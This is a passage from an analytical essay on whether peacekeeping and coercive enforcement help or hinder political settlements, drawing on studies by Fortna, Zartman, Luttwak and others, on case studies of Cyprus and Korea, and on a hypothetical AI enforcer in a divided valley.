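| None | 21 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Unarmed observers | 7 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Traditional | 8 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 5 | 0.57 | 1.88 |

Enforcement missions did worst in both periods, and over the longer period war was more likely with them than without peacekeepers. But the estimates are very uncertain. Given the standard error of the 0.57 figure, the true effect could be anything from a reduction in risk of about 90 percent to a fourfold increase. Enforcement missions also went to different kinds of wars, which all had at least three factions and tended to be deadlier than the wars that received no peacekeepers. Fortna's later book found that armed missions allowed to use force and missions that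 only observed had similar benefits.

Other studies link stronger mandates to greater success. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri concluded that missions are more likely to succeed when they deploy large contingents with robust mandates. In *Simulating the Effect of Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2011) found that only missions with robust mandates had a strong effect on major conflicts.

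The disagreement is partly about what researchers count as force. A mission can be authorized to fight but rarely do so, and it can also have more money, soldiers and political support than an observer mission. Its mandate may work as a threat, or it may only be a sign that powerful states care about the outcome. Neither would show that defeating or disarming people is enough to produce peace.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from eastern Congo, where the Force Intervention Brigade began operations in 2013. Zeng compared 130 squares of land over four quarters, before and after the offensive operations began. The bases did not move, and the reinforcements did not fully arrive until the end of the period, so the main change was in what the peacekeepers could do. In the first quarter of full operations, total deaths fell by about 22 percent in squares with peacekeepers relative to squares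 without them. Deaths in fighting between armed forces fell by about 31 percent, but deaths from attacks on civilians did not clearly change.

This is weak evidence that coercion reduces violence. Only 11 to 13 squares had peacekeepers in any quarter, and both reductions were significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The comparison also covers just three months of offensive operations. The UN's brigade fought alongside the Congolese army, whereas an impartial enforcer would also have had to stop the army's attacks.

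### From peacekeepers to an AI enforcer

An AI would not need consent, so it could operate in places that have refused peacekeepers, including countries with large armies. The groups it would face there are largely missing from the successful cases. It would also lose the reassurance that consent provides, since neither group in the valley can agree to admit the AI as a sign that it wants peace.

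Fortna's results weaken the objection that prior agreements, rather than peacekeepers, explain the calm. She found that consent-based missions were less common after formal treaties than after informal truces, and that treaties had no statistically significant effect on how long peace lasted. This is some evidence that outsiders can help keep peace without a formal settlement. It is limited because a weak effect would be hard to detect in so few cases, and because the data did not separate formal ceasefires from political settlements. Even an informal truce normally means that leaders chose to stop fighting, which the groups in the valley never did.

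The AI would probably be better than peacekeepers at detecting an attack and establishing who fired first. It could also physically stop a reprisal, so an accidental shooting would be much less likely to start a war. This is an inference from Fortna's mechanisms, and no mission has had such abilities. Unless someone added other methods to its role, the AI would not pay people to keep the peace, help rebels become a political party or persuade anyone that an election will be fair. If Howard is right about which methods work best, the valley AI relies on the method with the poorest record, although it would have far more force than any mission in that record.

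Fortna's data also suggest that the hostility left by a war affects whether peace lasts, even when peacekeepers are present. With peacekeeping and the other factors held constant, the risk of recurrence was roughly 60 percent higher after a war with ten times as many deaths. This difference appeared to grow the longer peace lasted. Fortna thought that high death tolls might make it harder for people to live beside those responsible for the killing. She cautioned that the link might not be causal, since disputes that are especially hard to settle could produce both deadlier wars and more relapses.

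## Does stopping the fighting make a settlement less likely?

Most research on peacekeeping is about whether war returns, rather than whether the former enemies settle their dispute. Some scholars suspect that peacekeepers make a settlement less likely, because people who have stopped suffering have less reason to compromise. Their standard example is Cyprus, where UN troops arrived in 1964 and the two communities still have no agreement. Other scholars expect calm to make a settlement more likely. There is less evidence about settlements than about violence, and it is mixed.

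### Ripeness

The political scientist William Zartman argued that the timing of peace talks matters as well as the content of the proposals. He considered a conflict ripe for negotiation when two conditions hold. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither side believes it can win by escalating and both find the deadlock painful. The second is a sense on both sides that some negotiated solution is possible, even if nobody can yet describe it. Zartman (2007) calls this a "Way Out" in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*.

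Diplomats have used the same idea. In 1974, Henry Kissinger called stalemate "the most propitious condition for settlement," as quoted in Zartman's chapter in the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000). The United States Institute of Peace's handbook for mediators, *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, advises that parties resolve a conflict only when someone forces them to or when they feel trapped in a damaging predicament they cannot escape alone.

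Zartman describes the onset of a hurting stalemate as a change in how the parties see their conflict, from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a game of Chicken. In both games, each side can hold out or give way, and does best if it holds out while the other gives way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst result for a side is to give way alone, so it holds out whatever it expects the other to do. In Chicken, the worst result is for both to hold out, so a side that expects its enemy to hold out does better by giving way. The pain of the stalemate is what makes holding out together the worst result, so an enforcer that removes that pain can return the parties to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

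A numerical example of the bargaining range leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the valley yields 100 units a year, the upstream group holds 80 and the downstream group 20, and each loses 15 a year in a deadlocked war. Continuing the war is worth 65 to the upstream group and 5 to the downstream group. Both would therefore gain from any settlement that gave the upstream group between 65 and 95 units, including one in which it gave back land yielding 10 units. If an enforcer stops the war at no loss to either group, they keep their 80 and 20 units without a settlement, and one of them would reject any other split because it would be worse off.

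Ripeness theory is hard to test, because often the only sign that a stalemate hurt enough is that the parties began to talk. Hinkkainen Elliott, Polo and Reyes (2020), in *Making Peace or Preventing It?*, add that each side in a stalemate may wait for the other to propose talks, because proposing them reveals doubts about winning. They also object that the theory treats negotiation as a single event, whereas the sides in a civil war may negotiate many times.

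### Peacekeepers and diplomacy

*The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma* (Greig and Diehl, 2005) was an early statistical test of whether peacekeeping helps or hinders a negotiated settlement. Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues describe the results as mixed, and count Greig and Diehl among the scholars who doubt that peacekeeping does much to end conflicts through negotiation.

Even a clear link between peacekeepers and failed diplomacy would be hard to interpret, because missions may stay longest where a settlement was never in reach. The study also mainly covered the Cold War, when missions were smaller than in recent decades and the UN often sent unarmed personnel after a ceasefire. It recorded only whether peacekeepers were present, not how many. But the older missions may be the better comparison for the valley AI in one respect, because they also monitored places where the fighting had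 already stopped.

### The case for calm first

There are also good reasons to expect calm to make a settlement more likely. Each new killing makes a concession look like surrender, and a leader who offers one may lose office to a rival who promises revenge. After a few years without killings, the same leader can present a compromise as prudent. Farmers who have seen their neighbours keep a truce may be more willing to believe those neighbours would keep a treaty. An enforcer can also make Zartman's way out more believable by guaranteeing whatever the two sides agree. Walter thought most civil war settlements lacked such a guarantee.

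The main statistical support comes from Kathman and Benson's *Cut Short?* (2019), which used monthly data on peacekeeping troop numbers in ongoing civil wars and found that larger deployments shortened the time to a negotiated end. Kathman and Benson had worried that peacekeepers might reduce the killing but prolong the war, which could increase total deaths. For example, a war that kills 200 people a month for six years causes 14,400 deaths, more than the 12,000 from a war that kills 500 a month for two years. In a University at Buffalo press release about the study, *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful resolutions* (2019), Benson said it takes about 10,000 troops to make a significant difference.

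Their explanation only partly supports the view that calm helps bring about a settlement. They argue that troops help the sides share information and provide security guarantees, but also that troops make combat harder. An army with 10,000 peacekeepers in its way must sacrifice more for each gain, so a stalemate hurts it more. They also count ceasefires as well as peace agreements as successes. The finding is therefore good evidence that large missions bring wars to a formal end sooner, but weaker evidence that they help anyone settle the dispute. Gilligan and Sergenti had found no such effect in ongoing wars.

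Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues measured talks directly, using data on 106 pairs of governments and rebel groups in Africa from 1989 to 2009, with 341 instances of open, formal negotiation. Talks were less likely in the month after the UN had more troops in place, controlling for the strength of the rebels, the length of the war, outside mediation and other factors. The result was significant at the 10 percent level in the full sample and at the 5 percent level when they compared only similar cases. They suggest that battles show each side how strong and determined the other is, so troops who prevent battles leave both sides unsure what terms to accept.

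More UN troops were associated with more talks only where the rebels used terrorism. Hinkkainen Elliott and colleagues argue that this is because governments negotiate when rebels can hurt them more than they can hurt the rebels. Peacekeepers hampered the government's army and made repression more embarrassing, but they could not stop small groups from attacking civilians. In Burundi, the rebel group Palipehutu-FNL refused to join a ceasefire in 2003. It continued its attacks after UN troops arrived the next year and claimed responsibility for a massacre at the Gatumba refugee camp. The government then negotiated with the group, which signed a ceasefire in 2006. In the statistical model, the chance of talks there in a given month is 64 percent, compared with 38 percent without UN troops and 5 percent without terrorism.

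Only 15 of the pairs had UN troops in their country, so these estimates rest on few conflicts. Of those 15, all nine in which the rebels used terrorism held talks at some point, as did four of the other six. The data exclude secret talks, although many peace processes begin with them. The study's correction for the UN's choice of conflicts relies on the presence of child soldiers, which makes a mission more likely. It works only if child soldiers have no other influence on whether a government will talk, which is difficult to verify.

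The two studies may not contradict each other. A conflict leaves the African data when it ends, so if large missions quickly ended the wars that were easiest to settle, the remaining months of data for those missions would come disproportionately from wars that were harder to settle. Talks would then look rarer under large missions even if those missions had helped.

### Ceasefires before a clear result

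The strategist Edward Luttwak went much further than the ripeness theorists. In *Give War a Chance* (1999), he argued that war can resolve political conflicts, but only if it continues until one side wins or both are exhausted. In his view, outsiders who impose a ceasefire give the armies time to recruit and rearm. He blamed two Security Council ceasefires for prolonging the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49, which he thought might otherwise have ended within weeks.

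Luttwak also objected to lasting armistices that don't lead to a negotiated peace. He argued that they shield the weaker side from the consequences of refusing concessions, leaving it no reason to make any. His main example was Bosnia after the Dayton accords of 1995, which he thought had left three armed camps in a suspended war. Since none of them faced defeat, he argued, none had enough incentive to negotiate a lasting settlement, and all gave priority to preparing for the next war. He also thought the UN's camps for Palestinian refugees had kept resentments as fresh as they were in 1948. He wanted outsiders to stay out of most small wars and said the UN would do more for peace by helping the strong defeat the weak.

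More than 25 years later, war has not returned to Bosnia. Its politics remain divided along the lines of the war, as Luttwak expected, but its people were spared the further fighting that he thought would settle the conflict. He accepted that an uninterrupted war would have caused more suffering and an outcome that some would consider unjust. That harm would have been certain, and he could only guess that a better peace would follow.

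Many wars also don't end through exhaustion. Sudan's north and south fought from the 1950s until 2005 with one long pause, and in wars over diamonds or timber some commanders live better than they would in peacetime. Luttwak's argument can explain such cases if the fighting was too limited to exhaust anyone, but then his remedy would require a far more destructive war. Even a decisive victory mainly takes away the loser's ability to fight. The loser may still feel wronged, and the winner then enforces the peace.

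Luttwak supported his claim with examples, and Werner and Yuen (2005) tested part of it statistically in *Making and Keeping Peace*. They argued that a ceasefire is precarious if either side thinks another war would bring it better terms, even if the agreement has strong provisions for monitoring and penalties. Ceasefires reached under third-party pressure, which they called "unnatural", were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which the battles consistently favored one side, because the results made it clearer what terms each side could expect.

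Other studies also find that peace lasts longer after a clear outcome. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined wars between states from 1914 to 2001 and found that peace lasted longer when a foreign power had replaced the loser's government. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) found that peace after civil wars broke down more often following negotiated settlements than following victories. UN peacekeepers did little to prolong peace in general but did seem to help when they were backing a settlement.

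Pechenkina's *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2019) later reached a different conclusion from Werner and Yuen. It compared the effects of outside diplomatic, economic and military pressure in a sample of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires that broke down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. These results held when she compared the most similar ceasefires with and without pressure. She reasoned that all such pressure leaves at least one side unhappy with the terms, but that severe pressure makes another war so damaging that the unhappy side would rather renegotiate, whereas condemnation from abroad is too mild to have that effect.

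Pechenkina's result seriously weakens any general claim that imposed ceasefires fail. It weakens the claim that these ceasefires leave disputes unsettled less, because her study, like Werner and Yuen's, measures how long the peace lasted, so a ceasefire that holds for 50 years without a treaty counts as a success in both.

### When peace costs the parties nothing

The valley AI would make war unattractive, as military pressure does in Pechenkina's study, but unlike every enforcer in these studies, it would also make going without a settlement almost painless. Rivals separated by peacekeepers usually still pay for armies, lose trade, and suffer deaths in occasional incidents. If the AI spares the rivals in the valley all of that, they will have even less reason to negotiate than rivals under peacekeepers do.

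The downstream group would lose more leverage than the upstream group. The upstream group already has most of the land, so it can wait indefinitely. The downstream group still wants a settlement but can no longer threaten harm to get one. In the African wars, peacekeeping was associated with more talks where the weaker side could still cause harm despite the peacekeepers. An AI that stopped terrorism as reliably as it stopped battles would save many lives, but it would also remove the leverage that led some governments to negotiate. This is an inference from 15 pairs of enemies, though it also follows from the bargaining model. The downstream group might turn to boycotts, strikes or appeals to outsiders, but these would work only if the upstream group needed its trade, its labour or the outsiders' approval.

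Some disputes would become easier to settle. Suppose the upstream group holds a ridge that it values at 10 units as pasture and another 30 for defence, while the downstream group would pay 20 for it because its ancestors' graves are there. Without an enforcer, the upstream group would want at least 40, so no price suits both. If it trusts the AI to prevent attacks permanently, it needs the ridge only as pasture, and any price between 10 and 20 leaves both groups better off. Complete enforcement should therefore help more when groups refuse to settle out of fear than when they refuse because they like what they have.

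A settlement could also offer something that a truce does not. Suppose a shared dam would be worth 10 units a year to each group, but neither will build it until they settle who owns the valley. The upstream group would then accept as little as 70 units of land, and the downstream group would let it have as much as 90. Ripeness theorists call this a mutually enticing opportunity. It can replace pain as a reason to negotiate, but it has to be worth more to the upstream group than the land it would give up. The AI does not create such an opportunity by preventing violence, and it could even remove one if it made the valley so safe that investors would build the dam without waiting for a settlement.

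## What have decades of truce without settlement produced in Cyprus and Korea?

Cyprus and Korea have each gone more than fifty years without a settlement or a return to full-scale war. In Cyprus, UN peacekeepers have stood between Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots since 1964. In Korea, two armies and their allies have kept an armistice since 1953, mainly by threatening each other. Cyprus is closer to the valley, while Korea's truce has lasted without an impartial force in the middle. Both cases are well known because their truces lasted, so we can't use them to judge how often truces last, but we can use them to see what happens to a dispute left unsettled for two generations.

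### Cyprus before the partition

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. About 77 percent of its people were Greek Orthodox and 18 percent Muslim Turks. The constitution guaranteed the Turkish Cypriots a vice-president with a veto, 30 percent of civil service jobs and 40 percent of places in the army. *Assessing the Effectiveness of the United Nations Peacekeeping Force in Cyprus (UNFICYP)* (Novosseloff, 2021) describes a state that neither community had really wanted. Most Greek Cypriots had hoped for union with Greece and thought the Turkish Cypriots' share of power unfair, while Turkish Cypriots regarded it as their protection against the majority. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments, including one to abolish the veto.

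Fighting broke out in Nicosia, the capital, on 21 December. The violence and its aftermath killed 364 Turkish Cypriots and 174 Greek Cypriots, and another 250 people went missing. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled their homes, and their community withdrew into some 45 enclaves. The Security Council created a peacekeeping force in March 1964, which grew to more than 6,000 soldiers that year. Novosseloff credits it with keeping some incidents from escalating, although it could not protect people across the whole island. Serious clashes followed in August 1964 and November 1967. After the second, Turkey threatened to invade, and only shuttle diplomacy by the American envoy Cyrus Vance prevented an invasion.

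On 15 July 1974, Greece's military government backed a coup against President Makarios, who no longer favoured union with Greece. Five days later about 7,000 Turkish soldiers landed on the north coast. They took about 5 percent of the island, then advanced again in August, after talks in Geneva failed, until they held more than a third. About 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south and 50,000 Turkish Cypriots moved north. Estimates put the dead at several thousand. UN peacekeepers sheltered Makarios at one of their bases and kept both armies out of Nicosia's airport, but they could not stop the coup or the invasion.

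Novosseloff thinks no peacekeeping operation could have fought off a state's army. An AI that could disable weapons might have stopped the Turkish landing, but it would have needed authority over Greek and Turkish forces as well as Cypriot ones. If the AI in the valley controlled every weapon there but none beyond the hills, a neighbouring state that sympathized with one of the groups could send in troops, as Turkey did.

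### The line since 1974

The buffer zone that divides Cyprus is 180 kilometres long and between three metres and seven kilometres wide. The two sides have never signed a ceasefire agreement. In August 1996 a mob beat a Greek Cypriot protester to death in the zone, and three days later gunfire from the Turkish side killed another as he climbed a flagpole. According to Novosseloff, people have often called Cyprus "a conflict without casualties" since that year.

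The peacekeepers probably deserve only part of the credit. In 1964 a force of more than 6,000 could not prevent battles between communities that lived side by side, but 759 soldiers and 62 police officers were enough in June 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). Between those dates, the flight of 210,000 people left almost everyone on their own community's side of the line, which removed most of the occasions for neighbours to fight. Turkey also stationed tens of thousands of soldiers in the north, which made any attempt to retake it hopeless. So the calm owes much to an act of force that displaced about two fifths of the Greek Cypriots and half of the Turkish Cypriots. The valley AI would have to keep the peace without such a displacement, since its two groups still live close together.

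The peacekeepers are good at keeping small disputes from escalating. In November 2025, Turkish soldiers entered the buffer zone five times near the village of Déneia to challenge Greek Cypriot farmers and dispute where the line ran. The United Nations (2026) reported in January that peacekeepers had quickly defused the confrontations and that there had been no significant incidents in the zone over the past year. A more dangerous dispute followed in April 2026 on the plateau at Pyla, a village in the zone where Greek and Turkish Cypriots both live. Turkish forces brought 15 armoured vehicles up to the ceasefire line, and Turkish Cypriot police began patrolling land that the UN considers part of the zone. The UN sent more patrols, stationed peacekeepers there permanently and negotiated with both sides. By mid-June the plateau was calm, though the UN described the situation as delicate.

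Both armies in Cyprus keep preparing for war. The UN recorded 166 military violations in the six months to the end of May 2026, nearly half of them construction work. Violations were well above that level in 2023, with 118 in October alone, but what the armies have built remains. The Greek Cypriot National Guard has 340 concrete firing positions along the line, 13 of them deep inside the buffer zone, and the Republic requires some new civilian buildings near the line to include military positions. The Turkish forces have dug a trench system almost four kilometres long outside the abandoned resort of Varosha. Together, the two armies have put up 98 surveillance towers. The UN can record all this and object to it, but has no power to remove it.

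The force's impartiality is also disputed. It operates with the consent of the Republic of Cyprus, whose government has had no Turkish Cypriot members since the crisis of 1963–64. The Republic and Greece together pay nearly half of the force's $57.3 million annual budget. According to Novosseloff, many Turkish Cypriots for these reasons think the force is biased, while Greek Cypriots see it as a necessary buffer against the Turkish army.

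### Three chances to settle

On 23 April 2003 the Turkish Cypriot authorities unexpectedly opened a crossing in Nicosia, and 200,000 people crossed within ten days without incident. After 29 years of separation, very few people seem to have been waiting to attack the other side. But most of those who crossed did not stay in contact. Novosseloff found that people who crossed out of curiosity seldom crossed again, and that by 2021 only half of Cypriots in the south had ever visited the north.

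A year after the crossing opened, both communities voted on the Annan Plan, a UN proposal to reunite the island as a federation. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it and 76 percent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. One week later the Republic of Cyprus joined the European Union, whose leaders had decided in 1999 not to require a settlement first. Greek Cypriots could therefore reject the plan and lose little. Turkish Cypriots remained in a state that only Turkey recognizes and where EU law still does not apply.

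The vote supports the suspicion that a tolerable truce weakens the demand for a settlement, but it differs from the valley example, where the group holding the land has the least reason to negotiate. The Turkish Cypriots were 18 percent of the population and held 36 percent of the island, yet they voted for a plan that would have given some of it back. They were also isolated and poorer than the Greek Cypriots, who had lost the land but kept the recognized government, and whose economy had returned to growth of 4 to 5 percent a year. Each side's vote depended on how well it could live without an agreement, and land was only part of that.

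The last full negotiation collapsed in July 2017 at Crans-Montana in Switzerland. One of the main obstacles was whether Turkey would withdraw its troops and give up the right to intervene that it had held since 1960. Greek Cypriots saw the troops as a threat that a settlement should remove, while many Turkish Cypriots saw them as the only protection that had ever worked. This is a commitment problem of the kind Walter found in civil wars, and a guarantor that both sides trusted might have helped to solve it. After 1974, the UN force was a poor candidate for that role. An enforcer that could stop an attack on either community would have a better chance, but only if someone used it to back an agreement.

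Formal talks on Cyprus had not resumed by early December 2026, although the leaders now meet often. Turkish Cypriots elected a new leader, Tufan Erhürman, in October 2025. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a series of meetings between him and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, at least one without a mediator, but also continuing disagreement over the terms, order and guarantees of any new negotiation. Cyprus Mail's *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on 9 November to open two crossing points. The two sides had been discussing four since March 2025. Cyprus Mail's *UN chief seeks way forward on Cyprus talks says Christodoulides* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called both leaders to New York for 10 December to work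 out how negotiations could resume. The peacekeepers' mandate runs until 31 January 2027.

### Korea's armed truce

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South to unify the country by force. It killed between two and three million people, most of them civilians, and ended with the two sides close to where they had started. The armistice of 27 July 1953 was a military agreement between North Korea, China's volunteer army and the UN Command, the American-led coalition that had fought for the South. South Korea's government refused to sign it. The armistice created a demilitarized zone about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, a joint commission to discuss violations, and a small body of officers from neutral countries to observe, but it did not put a peacekeeping force between the armies.

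In Korea, each side relies on being able to hurt the other. The United States signed a defence treaty with the South in 1953 and still keeps about 28,500 troops there. The North has had a treaty with China since 1961. The North also has artillery within range of Seoul, a city of more than nine million people about 50 kilometres from the border, and it tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017.

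This arrangement has allowed much more killing than the one in Cyprus. From 1966 to 1969, infiltration and firefights near the zone killed 299 South Koreans, 43 Americans and 397 North Koreans. In January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos came within a few hundred metres of the South Korean president's residence, and two days later the North seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*. North Korean agents killed 21 people with a bomb in Rangoon in 1983 and 115 on a Korean Air flight in 1987. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, which the North denies. That November, North Korean artillery killed four people on the island of Yeonpyeong.

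Cyprus and Korea differ most clearly in how trivial quarrels play out. At Déneia in Cyprus, peacekeepers dealt with quarrelling farmers and soldiers by turning up. In Korea, on 18 August 1976, American and South Korean soldiers went to prune a poplar that blocked the view between two posts in the demilitarized zone. North Korean soldiers told them to stop, then killed two American officers with axes and clubs. Three days later the United States and South Korea sent engineers to cut the tree down, backed by infantry, helicopters and B-52 bombers. The North did not resist, and its leader, Kim Il Sung, sent a message of regret. Deterrence worked, in that neither side wanted a war over a tree, but only after two deaths and a confrontation in which a nervous soldier could have started one.

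Choi (2026) writes in *Peace First* that the military hotlines, which might help contain such an incident, are now dormant and that the two armies have no working mechanism for managing a crisis. In December 2023 Kim Jong Un declared that the two Koreas were no longer kin but two hostile states at war. The North then demolished its monuments to unification, cut the road and rail links, disbanded the agencies that had handled relations with the South and declared a 2018 military agreement void. Its revised constitution drops the goal of unification but does not explicitly call the South a hostile state. A researcher at Korea University told the Taiwanese site 轉角國際 udn Global that this omission was no sign of a softer line, because the North now treats Southerners as a different nation (*南北敵對兩國論（下）*, 2026).

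South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has responded by offering coexistence. His government promises to respect the North's system, not to absorb it and to commit no hostile acts, and its 2026 white paper describes a peaceful relationship between two states that still aims at unification. The North refuses all dialogue. *Why North Korea prefers a 'hostile' neighbour to Seoul's peace efforts* (Park, 2026) reported in June that Lee's hopes were dimming as Pyongyang pledged an arms build-up. The South's ministries also disagree. *Ministries clash over whether to call North Korea 'principal enemy'* (Bahk, 2026) reported that the defence ministry still uses that label, which the unification ministry says is incompatible with coexistence.

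### Counting the dead

| | Cyprus | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Last full-scale fighting | July–August 1974 | 1950–1953 |
| What keeps the truce | about 820 UN personnel, separate populations and a Turkish garrison | two large armies, alliances and nuclear weapons |
| Deaths in the fighting | about 540 in 1963–64, several thousand in 1974 | two to three million |
| Deaths since | few, and none across the line since 1996 | more than 900 in the incidents above |
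| Formal agreement | none | armistice, no peace treaty |

At the lower estimate of two million dead, the Korean War killed almost 1,800 people a day over its 1,128 days. The incidents since 1953 have killed about as many people as half a day of the war did. The list of incidents is incomplete, but even five times as many deaths would equal less than three days of the war.

These comparisons don't show how many lives the truces saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Both sides in Korea were exhausted by 1953 and might have stayed quiet for years anyway. The record is also a poor guide to the danger that remains. If the risk of another Korean war had been 1 percent in every year since 1953, the chance of getting through 73 years without one would have been 48 percent. With a yearly risk of 4 percent, it would have been about 5 percent. So the long truce makes a high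 yearly risk unlikely but is consistent with a risk of 1 percent. If another war killed two million people, a 1 percent risk would mean an average of 20,000 deaths a year, compared with the 13 or so a year that the incidents have caused.

The calculation assumes the same risk every year, which is surely wrong, but it shows why a truce that rests on the threat of catastrophe can look safer than it is. Cyprus's 52 quiet years are even weaker evidence of low risk, although a new war there would probably kill far fewer people. An AI enforcer would be hard to judge for the same reason, since decades without an attack would tell us little about the chance of a rare failure.

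### What the truces left open

Property is the most practical of the open questions in Cyprus. Greek Cypriots still hold title to much of the land in the north, where other people have lived for half a century. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Demopoulos v. Turkey* that owners had to take their claims to a commission in the north, which could offer money, an exchange or, in some cases, the property itself. The judges noted that some 35 years had passed and said that ordering Turkey to return the property in every case would be arbitrary. The owners kept a right to compensation, but the delay had weakened their claim to the houses.

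Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots cooperate best in the search for the missing. Scientists from both communities dig for remains together, and by June 2026 they had identified 1,076 of the 2,002 people on the official list, including 13 in the previous six months. At that pace, identifying the rest would take about 35 years, and few of their parents, widows or children would be alive by then.

Korea's divided families have even less time. About 134,000 people in the South have registered since 1988 to find relatives in the North, and roughly three quarters of them have died, so this grievance is disappearing without anyone having resolved it. The two governments last allowed reunions in August 2018. Most people who met a relative at a reunion did so only once, for a few hours under supervision.

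Recognition has changed more in Korea than in Cyprus. For over 40 years each Korean government claimed to represent the whole peninsula, and *The UN Divide* (Reddy, 2026) describes how they fought over this at the UN and in the capitals of newly independent states. Both joined the UN in 1991. The Turkish Cypriots declared their own state in 1983, and the Security Council called on all other countries not to recognize it. The dispute still affects minor matters. In the first half of 2026, the Turkish Cypriot authorities approved 21 of 54 requests for religious services in the north, down from 28 of 57 in the previous half-year.

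Both truces have also required the two sides to stay ready for war. South Korea spent about 61 trillion won on defence in 2025, or more than $800 per inhabitant, and most young men there serve for at least 18 months. Men in the much poorer North serve for most of a decade. The UN force in Cyprus costs about $48 a year for each person on the island, but this understates the island's military costs because it excludes the National Guard and the Turkish garrison. An impartial force that both sides trusted could in principle save them much of what Korea spends. The UN force has not done so in Cyprus because it could not protect either side from an invasion, and both sides know this.

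### Fading or hardening?

The 2004 vote on the Annan Plan suggests that disputes do not simply fade as the people who suffered in them die. According to Novosseloff, the votes against the plan in the south came largely from young people, from those who lived far from the line and from those who had not experienced the events of 30 years earlier. Young Greek Cypriots had grown up in a prosperous state without Turkish Cypriots in it, so the plan would have required them to share something they had always had to themselves. In the north, young people mostly voted for the plan because they saw it as the end of their isolation.

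Schools may also have prolonged the dispute. For the 2025–26 school year, the Turkish Cypriot authorities objected to 37 of the 97 primary textbooks and 54 of the 191 secondary textbooks intended for Greek Cypriot pupils in the north, saying they contained "incendiary language." Because the objections came from one party to the dispute, they are better evidence of mistrust than of what the books contain.

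Surveys give a more hopeful picture of Cyprus than the referendum did. In The Global Observatory's *Cyprus*, Novosseloff cites surveys in which 85.5 percent of Greek Cypriots and 67 percent of Turkish Cypriots want a solution that gives Turkish Cypriots political equality and Greek Cypriots security from Turkish influence. But that question describes what each community most wants without mentioning the concessions it would have to make. When Greek Cypriots voted on an actual plan that included concessions, 24 percent accepted it. Novosseloff also cites research that finds the public more willing to compromise than politicians, who associate compromise with betrayal.

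Opinion in the north has shifted both toward and away from reunification. Turkish Cypriots voted for reunification in 2004, chose a leader who wanted two separate states in 2020, and in 2025 replaced him with Erhürman, who favours a federation. The population has also changed. Novosseloff estimates that only about 150,000 of the 400,000 people in the north in 2021 were Turkish Cypriots, and that most of the others were settlers from Turkey and their families or foreign students. Any future plan will have to decide what happens to people born in the north to parents from Anatolia, which the negotiators of 1974 did not have to consider.

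Fewer South Koreans now think unification is necessary. In Seoul National University's annual survey, the share who did fell from about 64 percent in 2007, the first year, to about 37 percent in 2024. By then almost as many thought it unnecessary, including nearly half of those in their twenties. There are no comparable surveys of the North, where people could not safely give an honest answer.

Declining interest in unification has not brought peace to Korea. What Southerners have lost is mainly the wish to live in one country with Northerners. They still fear the North's weapons, and the North gave up unification while declaring the South its enemy. Two states that no longer claim each other's territory do have less to fight about, and if both accepted the border, partition would itself be a settlement. Some South Koreans consider that a defeat. At a forum in Seoul in November 2026, speakers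 warned that treating the Koreas as two states could make the division permanent, as Park Ung reported in *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent* (2026). They wanted the government to keep unification as a goal and to explain it to the young.

### Successes or comfortable deadlocks?

Someone born in Seoul the month after the armistice is now 73 and has never lived through a war in Korea. In that time South Korea became rich and democratic. Cyprus, with about 1.2 million people, was receiving more than four million tourists a year before the pandemic, many of whom never noticed that the island was divided. Both countries achieved this without resolving their conflicts. Most of the people Novosseloff interviewed believed that the UN presence had prevented further bloodshed. On this view, the truces are successes, and it is unfair to blame peacekeepers because negotiators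 failed to reach a settlement.

Novosseloff herself is more critical. She argues that the UN kept the peace so well that it created a comfortable status quo in which change means risk, so its success became part of the problem. The Secretary-General, U Thant, raised a similar concern early in the mission, telling the Security Council in June 1966 that peacekeeping was "a means and not an end" and could give the parties only a reasonable time to reach a settlement. The status quo is also comfortable for the Council's permanent members, who have avoided bold initiatives on Cyprus. Novosseloff thinks old missions like this one discourage change because diplomats assume that the smallest move could restart the fighting.

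Her argument rests on more than 80 interviews and the history of the talks, not on a comparison with similar conflicts, and the statistical research on whether peacekeeping hinders diplomacy is mixed. Korea counts against the idea that comfort is the main obstacle. Its truce has been expensive, frightening and sometimes deadly, yet Korea is no closer to a settlement than Cyprus. The comparison is imperfect because the stakes are higher in Korea, where the North's rulers could lose everything in a unified country. But in Cyprus, too, the worst suffering did not produce an agreement. The Geneva talks failed during the 1974 war. The island has come closest to a settlement after almost 30 years of calm, when EU membership gave the Turkish Cypriots something to gain.

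Comfort with the status quo explains the Greek Cypriot vote of 2004 better than it explains the deadlock as a whole. Disturbing that comfort might still be worthwhile, and some members of the Security Council have suggested benchmarks for ending the peacekeeping mission, tied to progress in the talks. Russia opposes any imposed timeline. Greek Cypriots rely on the peacekeepers as a buffer, while Turkish Cypriots have the Turkish army and tend to see the mission as part of a status quo they want to change. The threat of ending the mission would therefore mainly frighten Greek Cypriots, the militarily weaker side, into concessions.

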